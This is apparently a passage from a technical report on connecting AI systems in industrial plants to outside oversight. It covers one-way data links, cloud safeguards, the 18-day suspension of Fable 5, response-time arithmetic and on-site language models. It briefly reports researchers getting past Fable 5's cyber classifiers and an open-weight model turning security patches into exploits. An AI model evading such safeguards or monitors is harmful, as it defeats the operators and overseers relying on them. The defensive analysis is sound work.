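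Keeping the export small also reduces a risk raised in the same guidance, that a central collection of operating data can help an attacker plan more precise damage. But a fixed export limits the model to the signals already on the list. If it flags a turbine and an engineer elsewhere also wants to see the lubricating oil pressure, someone at the plant has to add that signal.

In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and other agencies published eight principles for OT connections. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* describes the recommended architecture as "Push-Only". NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) explains that the agencies intend the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements.

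Push can also let data into the plant, because ordinary network connections carry data both ways once they are open. The broker can send replies, and a compromised broker can send harmful ones. Many cloud products rely on this two-way traffic. A device in the plant connects to the vendor's server, keeps the connection open and receives instructions over it. The vendor could reconfigure an AI model at will, and the firewall's record would show only outgoing connections. An operator who wants data to leave and nothing to enter has to restrict the replies as well, or use hardware that can't carry them.

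### How a one-way link works

In the usual optical design, one fibre joins a card on the plant's side, which has a light source but no detector, to a card on the outside, which has a detector but no light source. Because the outside card can't produce light, even an intruder with full control of the outside server can't send anything back through this fibre, and no configuration error can make it possible.

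One-way links are difficult to use because most network software relies on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind most data transfers, two computers exchange three messages before any data moves, and the receiver then keeps acknowledging what has arrived. If an acknowledgement is missing, the sender retries and eventually stops. A historian connected directly to a one-way link would never get past the first of the three messages, because no reply could reach it.

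One-way links therefore have a proxy server on each side. The inner proxy connects to the historian as an ordinary client and returns the acknowledgements the protocol requires. It then extracts the readings, packs them into numbered packets and sends them across the link without waiting for a reply. The outer proxy unpacks them and writes them to a second historian, which users outside can query normally. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Best Practices for OT-to-Cloud Connectivity*, advanced gateways can load the data straight into commercial cloud services, with the outer proxy handling the certificates and the encrypted session.

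The historian's acknowledgements come from the inner proxy, so they prove only that the data got that far. If the outer proxy is switched off, the historian goes on reporting successful transfers. The sequence numbers reveal such losses, but only to the people outside. When packet 5,001 follows packet 4,998, the outer proxy can raise an alarm that two are missing, although it can't request them again. A gap shows up only when a later packet arrives, so the inner proxy also sends a small "still alive" message every few seconds. If these messages stop arriving, there is a fault.

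Redundancy makes up for many of the losses. The simplest method is to send everything twice. If the link loses one packet in 10,000 at random, it loses both copies of a packet only once in 100 million. Another method uses less bandwidth by adding one check packet to every group of, for example, ten, so that the outer proxy can rebuild any single missing packet from the others. Neither method helps if the outer proxy restarts and misses two minutes of traffic, because the copies and check packets are lost too. To fill such gaps, the inner proxy can store the day's readings and resend them all at night.

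The inner proxy also receives no feedback when it sends too fast, whereas with two-way traffic a busy receiver slows the sender down. Engineers therefore have to set a rate in advance that the outer proxy can always handle, which makes calculating bandwidth more important than on an ordinary network.

### Copying a historian outwards: a worked example

*New OT connectivity guidance*, a summary of the January 2026 principles by the security company Integrity360, describes historian replication into the buffer zone as a safe way to share operating data, provided the transfer is one-way. Suppose our gas-fired plant records 10,000 signals once per second. Each reading takes 20 bytes: 4 for the signal's number, 8 for the time, 4 for the value and 4 for a code that shows whether the sensor was working.

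10,000 signals × 1 sample per second × 20 bytes = 200,000 bytes per second, or 1.6 megabits per second

Sending everything twice doubles this to 3.2 megabits per second, and packet headers and sequence numbers might add another 25%, bringing the total to 4 megabits per second. That would use 4% of a modest 100-megabit-per-second link.

The spare capacity is useful after a failure. If the outer proxy is down for a day, someone outside has to phone the plant and ask for the missing data. At 4 megabits per second, a day of traffic is about 43 gigabytes. In its fictional example of a generator maintenance model, CISA caps data collection at 80% of network bandwidth. The same cap here would leave 76 megabits per second for the backlog, enough to complete the copy in about 76 minutes.

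Vibration data can exceed the link's capacity. A sensor may take 20,000 samples per second to catch a failing bearing. Even at 4 bytes per sample, without individual timestamps, 200 such sensors produce 128 megabits per second. Computers inside the boundary could instead calculate the vibration strength in 50 frequency bands and send only those values, once per second for each sensor. That takes 0.32 megabits per second, a reduction by a factor of 400.

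If the maintenance model on site works from the full vibration signal and the people overseeing it from outside receive only the 50 bands, they can't rerun it on the same inputs to find out why it raised an alarm. Operators can partly solve this by storing the full signal on site for some weeks and exporting a few minutes of it around each alarm.

### Seeing without acting, and acting without seeing

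An outward one-way link lets outsiders observe and judge an AI system and keep a record of it, but if they notice a fault, they have to phone the control room and persuade someone there to act. This may be good enough for a maintenance model that predicts failures a month ahead, but it is too slow for a model that adjusts a fuel valve every second.

The data they receive is also only as trustworthy as the outer proxy. An intruder on that proxy can't harm the plant but can falsify the copy, so important readings and logs need to be signed inside the plant before they cross.

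The one-way outward link may be able to keep working when an operator has to cut its other links. Waterfall Security claims that its gateways continue to export data in an isolation emergency, when a firewall connection is no longer allowed. The company sells these gateways, but its argument is sound for incoming attacks, because an intruder can't get in through a link that only carries data out. An operator that accepts the argument could let people outside the network monitor an AI system throughout an isolation period. The operator's isolation plan has to permit this explicitly, because staff who are told to cut every link would cut this one too.

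With an inward one-way link, a vendor can send new rules or a corrected model but gets no confirmation that the package arrived, that anyone installed it or that it works. Intelligence agencies and militaries have long used inward links on their networks because their main concern is secrets getting out. For a power plant, the greater danger is what comes in, and the hardware does not protect against a harmful file travelling in the permitted direction.

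Some sites install two one-way links, one in each direction. An instruction can then go in and the response can come out, which restores slow two-way traffic. This also gives an intruder a way to monitor malware and send it new instructions, which the makers of Stuxnet lacked. The pair is still harder to abuse than a firewall, because each proxy accepts only certain formats and no live session can run across the two links.

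Operators can narrow the inward path further. Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* lists "abstracting" the instructions that OT receives from outside among the unusual topics in the January principles. For example, the grid operator might send only the number of megawatts it wants. Equipment inside the plant would check that the number was within limits and write the actual commands itself. The same method would let a vendor ask an AI system to switch to its backup rules without being able to send it anything else.

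### Files carried by hand

At a site with no outside connection, someone carries files in on a USB drive or an optical disc. Engineers' laptops are also carried media, because engineers connect them to different networks on different days. The delay depends mostly on people. A model update may wait weeks for a maintenance window, and a log may stay inside until the next scheduled collection.

Many sites have a scanning station at the entrance, a separate computer that belongs to neither network. A contractor inserts a drive, and the station runs several malware scanners on the files and checks their digital signatures against a list of approved issuers. It then copies the accepted files to a second drive that belongs to the site, and the contractor's drive stays outside. The copying matters as much as the scanning, because a manipulated USB device can act as a keyboard and type commands,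 which a scan of its files would not reveal.

CISA asks for encryption of all data carried on removable media, signature checks before anyone can access the data, strict authorisation, regular audits of how staff use the devices, and training. It also suggests sandboxing files where feasible, by first opening them in an isolated environment to see what they do.

These checks can still miss new malware. A scanner can confirm that a model file contains no known virus, but finding out whether the model gives good advice takes a separate test before installation.

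The return trip needs as much care, because a drive that carries logs out of the plant and comes back for the next batch forms a two-way channel, however slow. Using a write-once disc or a new drive for each trip avoids the problem.

### Rules for traffic already inside

All four designs concern the boundary, but an AI system inside the plant is already past it. Zero trust, an approach to security for that situation, assumes that an intruder has already got in and trusts no user, device or message merely because of where it is in the network. CISA and its co-authors published guidance on adapting zero trust to OT on 29 April 2026. They call a blanket transfer of office methods to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible", because the equipment is old and safety takes priority.

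Their main tool is microsegmentation, which divides the control network into small groups with separate rules. The rules can apply to single data points in a controller, called tags. A maintenance model could then be allowed to read the exhaust temperature tag but not to write to the fuel valve tag. If the controller is too old to enforce these rules, a device in front of it must enforce them.

The guidance also advises against connecting the plant's user account system to the office's, so that a stolen office password won't work inside the plant. It prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody has altered it, and if a certificate expires, the messages remain readable and the process can continue. For old protocols that support neither, operators can add gateways that send the traffic through a secure tunnel.

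CISA recommends a staging server in the buffer zone for security software that expects a permanent connection to its vendor. The server downloads updates and pushes them inwards, so the protected computers never contact the vendor directly. Recordings of privileged sessions should be pushed out to storage that can't connect back to the OT network.

NSA followed on 8 October 2026 with a guidance sheet on hardening critical OT. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the guidance is mainly for military networks and defence contractors, although NSA considers it applicable to other critical infrastructure, and that the announcement set no deadline. NSA asks for continuous verification of workflows as well as users, devices and communications. Checking workflows could catch what the other checks miss, such as an authorised engineer's account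 loading a new control program at 3 a.m. with no maintenance planned. An AI agent with valid credentials could cause similar problems. According to ExecutiveGov, NSA also warns that adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces.

ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* notes that the sheet lists 84 activities, of which 26 are high-impact steps that organisations can take now. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that such lists can take a long time to carry out. It is behind schedule on its general move to zero trust, and its technical director of infrastructure says staff know how to update a router but have no unit to coordinate the job across 300 ships.

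Isolated sites can also have trouble checking identities, because this often depends on a central server elsewhere. At an event in December 2026, Justin Chin of the identity company Ping Identity recommended registering contractors locally in advance, so that they can still log in when the connection is down. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that he also suggested running new gateways in monitoring-only mode at first and tightening the rules gradually. An operator could introduce restrictions on an AI system in the same way, to find out which legitimate requests the restrictions would block before enforcing them.

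### Cost, remote support and bypasses

A one-way link needs two proxies, a second historian and software for each protocol that has to cross. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells this equipment, says that cheap gateway appliances have brought the cost down and that future sensors will have one-way hardware built in. Even if the equipment is cheap, somebody has to maintain the proxies and notice gaps in the data, and a small water utility may have nobody to do it.

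Losing remote support is a more serious objection. Vendors and contractors do much of their work for plants remotely, and an outward link prevents them from logging in. The vendor can study the exported data and talk a technician through the repair by phone, but this is slower and requires a competent technician on site. Alternatively, the plant can have a remote-access connection that stays physically disconnected until someone there turns a key. During a session, though, the site is as exposed as any other with remote access, so it still needs the jump host and the supervisor.

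None of these designs protects a network if traffic can bypass it. Even a genuine one-way link gives no protection if a technician has joined its two proxies with an ordinary cable to make maintenance easier. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports on recent attacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from other parts of the network. Walid Dimachkie of AppGate, who spoke at the same event as Chin, advised agencies to start by finding their existing remote-access paths, including those their security teams don't know about.

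Strict controls can encourage bypasses. An engineer who has to wait two days for permission to bring in a file may well connect a mobile phone instead. CISA tells operators who grant access only on request to do so promptly, because staff will otherwise set up unofficial systems. An AI product that works properly only with its vendor's cloud creates the same temptation, and staff who connect it may think they are changing a software setting rather than opening the boundary.

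## Where oversight run from the cloud stops working

An AI product's connection to its vendor can create a gap in a plant's network boundary, but the vendor also uses that connection to oversee the product. An operator who cuts the connection, or never installs it, loses safeguards that have become quite extensive.

### What a provider can do with a model it hosts

When a model runs on the provider's servers, every request and answer passes through them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how one large provider checks this traffic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look like help with a cyberattack. The user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked request.

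The company also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and it searches past use for patterns of misuse. Only the training becomes part of the model, so someone who runs a copy on their own server gets the trained refusals but has to supply the classifiers and the search for patterns separately.

Searching for patterns of misuse works best at a provider that sees requests from many customers. Suppose an intruder uses forty accounts and asks from each one for a different innocent-looking piece of an attack on one type of controller. The provider can connect the forty requests and suspend the accounts. A plant that runs its own model would see at most the requests sent to its own server.

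The provider can also change the safeguards for everyone at once. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which customers received without having to install anything. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. It also reports that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

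The speed causes a problem for industrial users. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so an engineer who asks for help with a control program may get an answer from Opus 4.8, a model the plant may never have tested. The plant can't run its usual tests before the change, because the provider decides when to make it and the plant finds out afterwards.

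A plant may still want those rapid changes in an emergency. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the countermeasures can reach only models that the company hosts or can update.

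### The suspension of Fable 5

A host's strongest power is to withdraw a model completely. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

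The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the order. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Bove (2026) independently reported Fable 5's return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

This was a very effective safeguard. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, a single company could have cut off every user remotely. But withdrawing a model that thousands of sites had copied onto disconnected servers would require each owner to hear of the order, accept it and delete the files.

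The same power to suspend a model leaves customers dependent on access they can lose. A plant that had built a procedure around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening through no fault of its own. According to Anthropic's statement, the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, so customers had little basis for estimating how long the suspension would last. The technical reason for the suspension is also disputed. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and its competitors', and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the suspension withheld very little from attackers.

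Few plants had probably come to rely on a model that was three days old. But the mechanism would work the same way on a model that had been in use for two years, when many more procedures would depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so a customer who had already tested a second model could switch to it. A plant that depends on a hosted model therefore needs a tested substitute, preferably from another provider, because the next order might cover all of a company's models.

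### What outsiders can still do at each boundary

These powers belong to a provider that hosts the model. If the model runs inside the plant, outsiders can oversee it only through whatever crosses the boundary. The table shows what remains of the five oversight functions for an outsider under each of the four boundary designs.

| Boundary design | Observing | Judging | Intervening | Updating | Recording |
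|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, buffer zone and jump host | Live | As good as the exported data | Remote session, if the site admits it | Through the buffer zone | Continuous copy outside |
| Brokered push | Live, for selected signals | Limited to those signals | Phone call, or a reply the site has agreed to accept | When the plant fetches the update | Continuous copy of what the plant sends |
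| Outward one-way link | Usually seconds late, for selected signals | Limited to those signals | Phone call | Carried media | Continuous copy, perhaps with gaps |
| Carried media | Days or weeks late | After the event | Phone call, based on old evidence | Carried media | Copy at each collection |

Overseers in the cloud first lose the ability to intervene. If the site has only an outward one-way link, they can intervene only by phoning the staff there. If data leaves the site on physically carried media, even a phone call is of limited use, because the caller's information about the AI is a month old.

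A plant can avoid much of this loss by keeping the AI outside the boundary. A hosted model that works in the business network on exported data keeps all the provider's safeguards. If the data left through a one-way link, the model's advice can return only when a person reads it and acts on it, so the hardware guarantees that the system stays advisory. The provider can change or withdraw the model at any time without stopping the turbine. This arrangement suits a monthly maintenance review but not a model that has to adjust a valve.

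When the AI runs inside the isolated network, some of the limits in the table follow from the purpose of the boundary. A link that only sends data out can't carry a stop command in, and nothing can cross while the connection is cut during an isolation period. A contract also can't shorten the distance to a data centre.

Money and contracts can ease the other limits. If the company's data policy forbids exporting operating data, its lawyers can negotiate where the provider stores the data, who sees it and when the provider deletes it. A faster link can carry the full vibration signal as well as a summary. For a fee, a provider can keep a turbine specialist on duty at night. An operator should check for these limits before blaming the air gap for poor oversight, because a plant with a good outward link may have nobody at the other end looking at the data.

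### How long a correction takes

Even with a working two-way connection, oversight from outside prevents harm only if it is quick enough:

export + network + judgement + return + action < time in which the process can do harm

Export is the time the relevant reading takes to leave the plant. The network carries the reading to the overseer, who judges whether something is wrong and sends back an instruction. A person or machine at the plant then has to act on that instruction.

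Suppose an AI system at the gas-fired plant changes set points, and an automated service in the cloud checks every change. The plant exports readings once per second, the network takes 0.05 seconds in each direction, the service takes 0.2 seconds to check a change, and plant equipment takes 1 second to restore the old set point. These figures are illustrative and describe a fast, well-designed system.

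1 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 1 = 2.3 seconds

Suppose the plant has only an outward one-way link and a human specialist watches from outside. The data takes a few seconds to arrive, the specialist needs 5 minutes to notice the change and decide that it is wrong, the phone call to the operator takes 2 minutes, and the operator needs 1 minute to act. The total is about 8 minutes, and the network accounts for almost none of it.

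The time available for a response varies widely between industrial tasks. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, allows 3 milliseconds for the fastest trip messages, which tell a breaker to open when a fault occurs. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so in that time a signal could reach a data centre at most 300 km away and return, even if every computer on the way worked instantly. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that delays of milliseconds can undermine some industrial systems, so time-critical work belongs near the equipment and less urgent work in the cloud.

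Other deadlines are long enough for people to act. NERC's operating rules give grid operators at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within its most critical limits. NERC's draft rules for cloud services would protect any service whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes of when it is needed. Anyone overseeing such an AI system from outside therefore has at most 15 minutes to intervene.

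| Situation | Time available | Automated check in the cloud (2.3 seconds) | Specialist by phone (8 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip message in a substation | 3 milliseconds | Too slow | Too slow |
| Misuse of a system in NERC's draft category | At most 15 minutes, often much less | Fast enough unless harm comes within seconds | Uncertain |
| Grid outside a critical limit | At most 30 minutes | Fast enough | Leaves 22 minutes or less for the remedy |
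| Forecast of a generator failure | 30 days | Fast enough | Fast enough |

Control-system polling increases the total delay. A SCADA control centre that polls its remote stations every 60 seconds may detect a change a full minute after it happens. If the cloud service depends on the same readings, its total delay rises from 2.3 seconds to as much as 61.3. A model that makes ten corrections per second could make about 600 before anyone outside saw the first. A faster internet connection would barely reduce the delay, because the polling happens inside the operator's own system.

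The time needed for judgement is the hardest to predict. If the specialist is asleep, it takes half an hour longer. CISA and its partners also warn that it may be difficult to understand how a model reached a decision, and that this can lengthen recovery. Automated judgement avoids the wait for a person, but it can also be slow. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of a language model that searches old maintenance records while a machine is failing, and takes so long that a small problem becomes a major one.

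An automated check fast enough to prevent harm has to act without a person's confirmation, so its mistakes reach the plant just as fast. If the cloud service reverses a correct set point, operators have to work out which of two AI systems is at fault while the process keeps changing. On-site equipment is therefore better suited to quick checks of simple limits, and outside reviewers are better suited to questions that can wait, such as whether the model's recommendations have steadily worsened since the last overhaul.

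### Hours and days without oversight

A connection that is fast enough also has to be there when something goes wrong. Suppose that oversight depends on the plant's internet link, a cloud platform and the monitoring service that runs on it, and that each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are working is:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.997, or 99.7%

The remaining 0.3% is about 26 hours a year without oversight. A second internet link that never fails at the same time as the first would remove about 9 of these hours. The other 17 or so come from outages of the platform and the monitoring service, which both links share.

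An average of 26 hours gives little indication of how the interruptions will be spread over time. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for about 14 and a half hours, longer than the roughly 9 hours that a service with 99.9% availability may be down in a whole year. According to the company's public summary, a timing error in automated software left the address record of a widely used database service empty. The software couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

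Outages like this also show why the simple multiplication can give the wrong result. Services that look separate may rely on the same database or login system, so they fail together. An operator who buys the model from one company and the monitoring from another may find that both run in the same region of the same cloud.

A service-level agreement usually entitles the customer to a credit on the bill when availability falls below the promised figure. That gives the provider a reason to invest in reliability, but the system still goes without oversight during an outage. A government order like the one against Fable 5 would probably fall outside such an agreement. That order lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, more than 16 times the 26 hours in the calculation above.

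Cloud-hosted oversight that needs a two-way connection is unavailable while a plant is isolated. If a plant cuts its connections for 90 days, roughly the Australian planning target, it loses that oversight for 2,160 hours. Even with perfect service for the rest of the year, the oversight would be available only 75% of the time. The law firm Crowell recommends that operators test whether critical operations can continue when outside providers fail. It also expects the US isolation guidance, although voluntary, to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident. An operator who had assumed the vendor would be watching the AI might have trouble defending that assumption.

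### Stopping the AI or letting it run

When the link fails, the plant has to stop the AI or let it run without outside oversight. Someone should make that choice beforehand. Otherwise, if the product needs its vendor's server, what happens will depend on whatever its programmers wrote for a failed connection.

Stopping the AI when it loses its cloud connection is usually the cautious option if the AI writes to the control system. But the plant must then be able to manage without the AI at any moment, including during a storm or a demand peak, so the operators have to keep practising skills they use for perhaps 26 hours a year. Automatic stopping also gives an attacker an easy way to disable the AI, since cutting a cable or overloading the internet connection is much simpler than breaking into a control network.

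Letting the AI run has the opposite weakness. An attacker who wants to misuse it would cut the link first so that nobody outside sees what follows. An ordinary fault can also do harm unseen. If the model begins to drift in the second week of a 90-day isolation period, its errors may accumulate for eleven more weeks before an outside specialist sees them.

Engineers often compromise with a grace period, but its length matters a great deal. If the 26 hours of outage come as 5-minute interruptions, there will be 312 a year. An AI that stopped at once would hand over to conventional control and take over again almost every day, and each handover could cause a sudden jump in a set point. With a 10-minute grace period, the AI would keep running through all 312 interruptions, but if it acts once per second, it could take 600 unwatched actions in each longer outage before it stopped.

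The right choice depends on what the AI is allowed to do. An advisory system can usually keep running if its screen tells staff that nobody outside is checking it. The maintenance model gives 30 days of warning, so it loses very little in a day without oversight. AI that monitors the network should also stay on, because a lost connection may be the first sign of an attack. But letting it block traffic by itself is harder to justify when no specialist can correct a false alarm. An AI that changes set points should return control to the conventional system within a period that engineers have derived from the process, or continue only within much narrower limits. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them are one way to automate this.

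Engineers need to design the return to conventional control separately. Keeping the AI's last set point may preserve a bad value, while jumping to a standard value may disturb the process. Moving gradually to a value that engineers have tested avoids both problems, though it takes time. When the connection comes back, the plant should restore the AI's permissions only after the connection has been stable for a while, since a faulty link can fail and recover many times in an hour.

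All of this assumes the plant knows when it has lost its overseers. With a two-way link, the outside service can send a short signal every few seconds, and equipment at the plant can react when the signals stop. A one-way link out of the plant can't carry those signals in. If the specialists' server crashes or their shift ends early, the plant keeps sending data and has no technical sign that nobody is reading it. Operators who use such a link need a separate check, such as a scheduled phone call, and a rule for what happens to the AI if the call doesn't come.

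### Why operators want the cloud anyway

The case for cloud oversight rests partly on the quality of the models. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own services and plans to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services. A plant can rent such a model without buying the hardware to run it, and gets improvements as the provider makes them. A hosted model may well be better at explaining an unusual alarm than any model that can run on a server next to the historian.

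Security tools are moving to the cloud too. Lew Folkerth works for ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in the United States, and is on the team writing NERC's cloud rules. Speaking for himself in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, Folkerth (2026) says that on-site tools for detecting attacks on individual computers are becoming less capable and more expensive than their cloud-based equivalents. Vendors of network monitoring and work management software are also switching to the cloud. An operator who runs everything on site may therefore end up with older tools that their vendors are about to abandon.

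Oversight from the cloud also helps where specialists are scarce. Few engineers understand both gas turbines and machine learning, and a rural water utility is unlikely to employ one, but a specialist at a vendor can watch fifty sites from one desk. Even with a delay of 8 minutes and gaps of 26 hours a year, this is clearly better than a local server that nobody checks.

Oversight from the cloud allows comparison across sites, which even an excellent local team can't reproduce. Suppose a certain bearing fault occurs once in 20 years of operation per turbine. A plant with one turbine may never have seen it, while a vendor monitoring 200 turbines will see about ten cases a year. If a model misses the fault on one turbine, the vendor can correct the model for the other 199. Attacks can also form a pattern across sites. When 30 Polish wind and solar farms lost communication on the same day, staff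 at each site could see only their own failed connection, which can have many harmless causes. Someone monitoring all 30 would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

NERC gives similar reasons for its work on cloud services, saying that cloud security tools can improve visibility and detection, limit the effects of an attack and speed up recovery. Its January 2026 roadmap, which Folkerth quotes, lists AI among the areas where cloud-based systems for grid operations are growing most.

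Most of these benefits require data to leave the plant and expertise to reach the people who work there. Far fewer require the cloud to control the plant directly. A vendor can compare data from 200 turbines over one-way outbound links and phone a plant that has a problem. The argument for a two-way connection is strongest at small, unstaffed sites, where nobody is present to act on a call, but those sites often have the weakest protection against anything else that comes through the connection.

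### Where NERC and FERC stand on the cloud

Current rules allow little of this for large parts of the US grid. NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to devices and the perimeter around them, and the owner has to prove compliance for each device. Folkerth points out that a cloud customer buys a service and may have no identifiable device to protect. Tom Alrich, a consultant who follows the standards closely, argues on Energy Central that most cloud use is impossible for high- and medium-impact systems, because the cloud provider can't supply evidence for the more than 100 requirements that apply. He sees at least two exceptions: low-impact control centres and certain uses of cloud software to handle sensitive system information. He knows of few companies that have tried either, and blames this on a lack of guidance from NERC.

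Some small companies run the control centres for their generators in the cloud, which is allowed while those centres count as low-impact. According to Folkerth, some of these companies are now reaching 1,500 megawatts, the threshold at which a control centre becomes medium-impact and stricter rules apply.

NERC is addressing this through Project 2023-09, on risk management for third-party cloud services. The drafting team spent most of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards, but gave up because it would have had to change too many of them. It now proposes a separate "100-series" of standards. Owners could choose between the old and new standards for each system, except that any system with a cloud component would have to use the new ones. For example, an owner could keep an on-site control system under the old standards while putting a cloud-hosted historian under the new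 ones.

The 100-series would set objectives and let owners decide how to meet them. For each system, the owner would write a security plan that explains the methods and divides responsibility between the owner and the cloud provider. A senior manager or a delegate would have to approve the plan at least every 15 months, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a summary by a compliance training company. In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects consequences for audits and vendor contracts too. An operator who needs a provider's logs to prove compliance will have to secure the right to them before signing the contract.

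Industry comments on the idea were mostly favourable, although many companies worried about maintaining two sets of rules indefinitely, and some asked for field trials first. NERC raised the project's priority in January 2026 and aimed to open a first ballot in September. In July it published drafts of four standards for informal comment, which closed on 21 August (Coyne 2026, *Standards Update*). By the end of August, none of the new standards had gone to a ballot, and HSI expected formal voting later in the year. Any standard that passes will need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and then a transition period, so it is unlikely to change what operators are allowed to do for some years.

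FERC has so far ruled on virtualization but not on cloud deployment. Its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order of 19 March, approves eleven revised standards that let owners run several virtual machines on shared hardware. They include the new version of CIP-005, the perimeter standard, and become enforceable on 1 July 2028. FERC had earlier described the changes as protecting "virtual and cloud-based technologies", but when the equipment maker GE Vernova asked it to address cloud deployment explicitly, the commission replied in a footnote that it had not considered the matter, which was outside the scope of the proceeding.

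The order shows how FERC thinks about oversight at a distance. NERC wanted to let owners exempt a system, such as a sealed device with few settings, from a requirement it technically can't meet, and choose their own alternative protection. FERC accepted the exemption but rejected occasional audits as sufficient supervision. Owners will have to report each use of the exemption and explain what they did instead, and NERC will have to send the commission yearly statistics. An AI appliance that can't produce the required logs might qualify, and the regulator would then at least learn that it exists.

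The draft 100-series could also apply to cloud oversight services. Its 15-minute test covers cloud services wherever they run, and it counts misuse as well as failure. A service that only reads exported data and alerts the plant by phone would probably fall outside the test. But if a vendor's cloud could stop an AI that controls a large generator, and a wrongful stop could disturb the grid within 15 minutes, the operator would have to protect the oversight service too.

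## Running a language model inside a plant

An operator who can't use the cloud, or doesn't want a plant to depend on it, can run a language model on a server inside the plant's network. Predictive models at the lower Purdue levels are often small enough to run on a controller. A language model is usually many thousands of times larger, and it needs supporting software that a cloud provider would otherwise maintain.

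### What has to be on site

Suppose the turbine at a gas-fired plant shuts down at night, and an engineer types a question about the cause. To log in, she needs an identity service that works without the head office. Software then searches the plant's manuals, procedures and incident reports for relevant passages, using an index that someone must have built beforehand. In one common method, a small embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model converts the engineer's question, and the software picks the passages with the closest lists. The language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

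An index of a million passages, each stored as 1,024 four-byte numbers, takes up only about 4 GB. Keeping the index current is harder than storing it. If nobody rebuilds it after an overhaul, the engineer may get an answer from the old procedure, with no indication on her screen that a newer one exists.

A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, which arrive as ordinary files. Inference software, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads them into memory and generates the text. This software depends on particular versions of graphics drivers and code libraries, which installers normally fetch from the internet. Someone outside the plant therefore has to gather the complete set and test the installation on a machine with no connection before carrying it in. A missing library that an office could download in a few minutes can require another trip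 through the scanning station at an isolated plant.

The software also needs security patches, which reach an isolated plant late. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did this after the developers had published the fixes but before users received them. A plant that installs patches months later gives attackers much more time, although they still have to reach the server.

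A commercial product may need a licence file that works offline and doesn't expire during an isolation period. Open-weight models generally need no licence server, but their terms can limit what a company may do with them. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted.

If a graphics processor fails, a replacement may take weeks to arrive. An operator can keep a spare server or go without the assistant until the part comes. Going without is cheaper and often reasonable for an advisory system, as long as staff can still find what they need in the manuals. At least two people on site should know how to restart the software, restore it from a backup and rebuild the index, so that someone can do this when the other is away. An isolated plant pays for all of this work, and for its own filters on questions and answers, whereas a cloud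 provider spreads such costs over thousands of customers.

### How much memory a model needs

Memory usually determines which model a plant can run. The weights take up:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For a model with 35 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each:

35 × 8 ÷ 8 = 35 GB

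The same model would take 70 GB to store at 16 bits per parameter and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each parameter less precise, so the plant should test the compressed version it intends to use rather than rely on published results for the full one.

The model also needs working memory for its context, which is the text of the question, the retrieved passages and the answer so far. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, a typical model stores two lists of numbers in each of its layers. Suppose it has 40 layers, each list has 1,024 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes:

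2 × 40 × 1,024 × 2 = 163,840 bytes per token

A context of 32,000 tokens, roughly a 50-page report, takes up about 5.2 GB of memory. Five engineers using contexts of that length at once need 26 GB, and adding the model itself brings the total to 61 GB. A server with 128 GB has room for this, the index and the operating system. A server with 48 GB could load the model but would serve only one or two people at a time. These figures are illustrative, and many recent models use less working memory.

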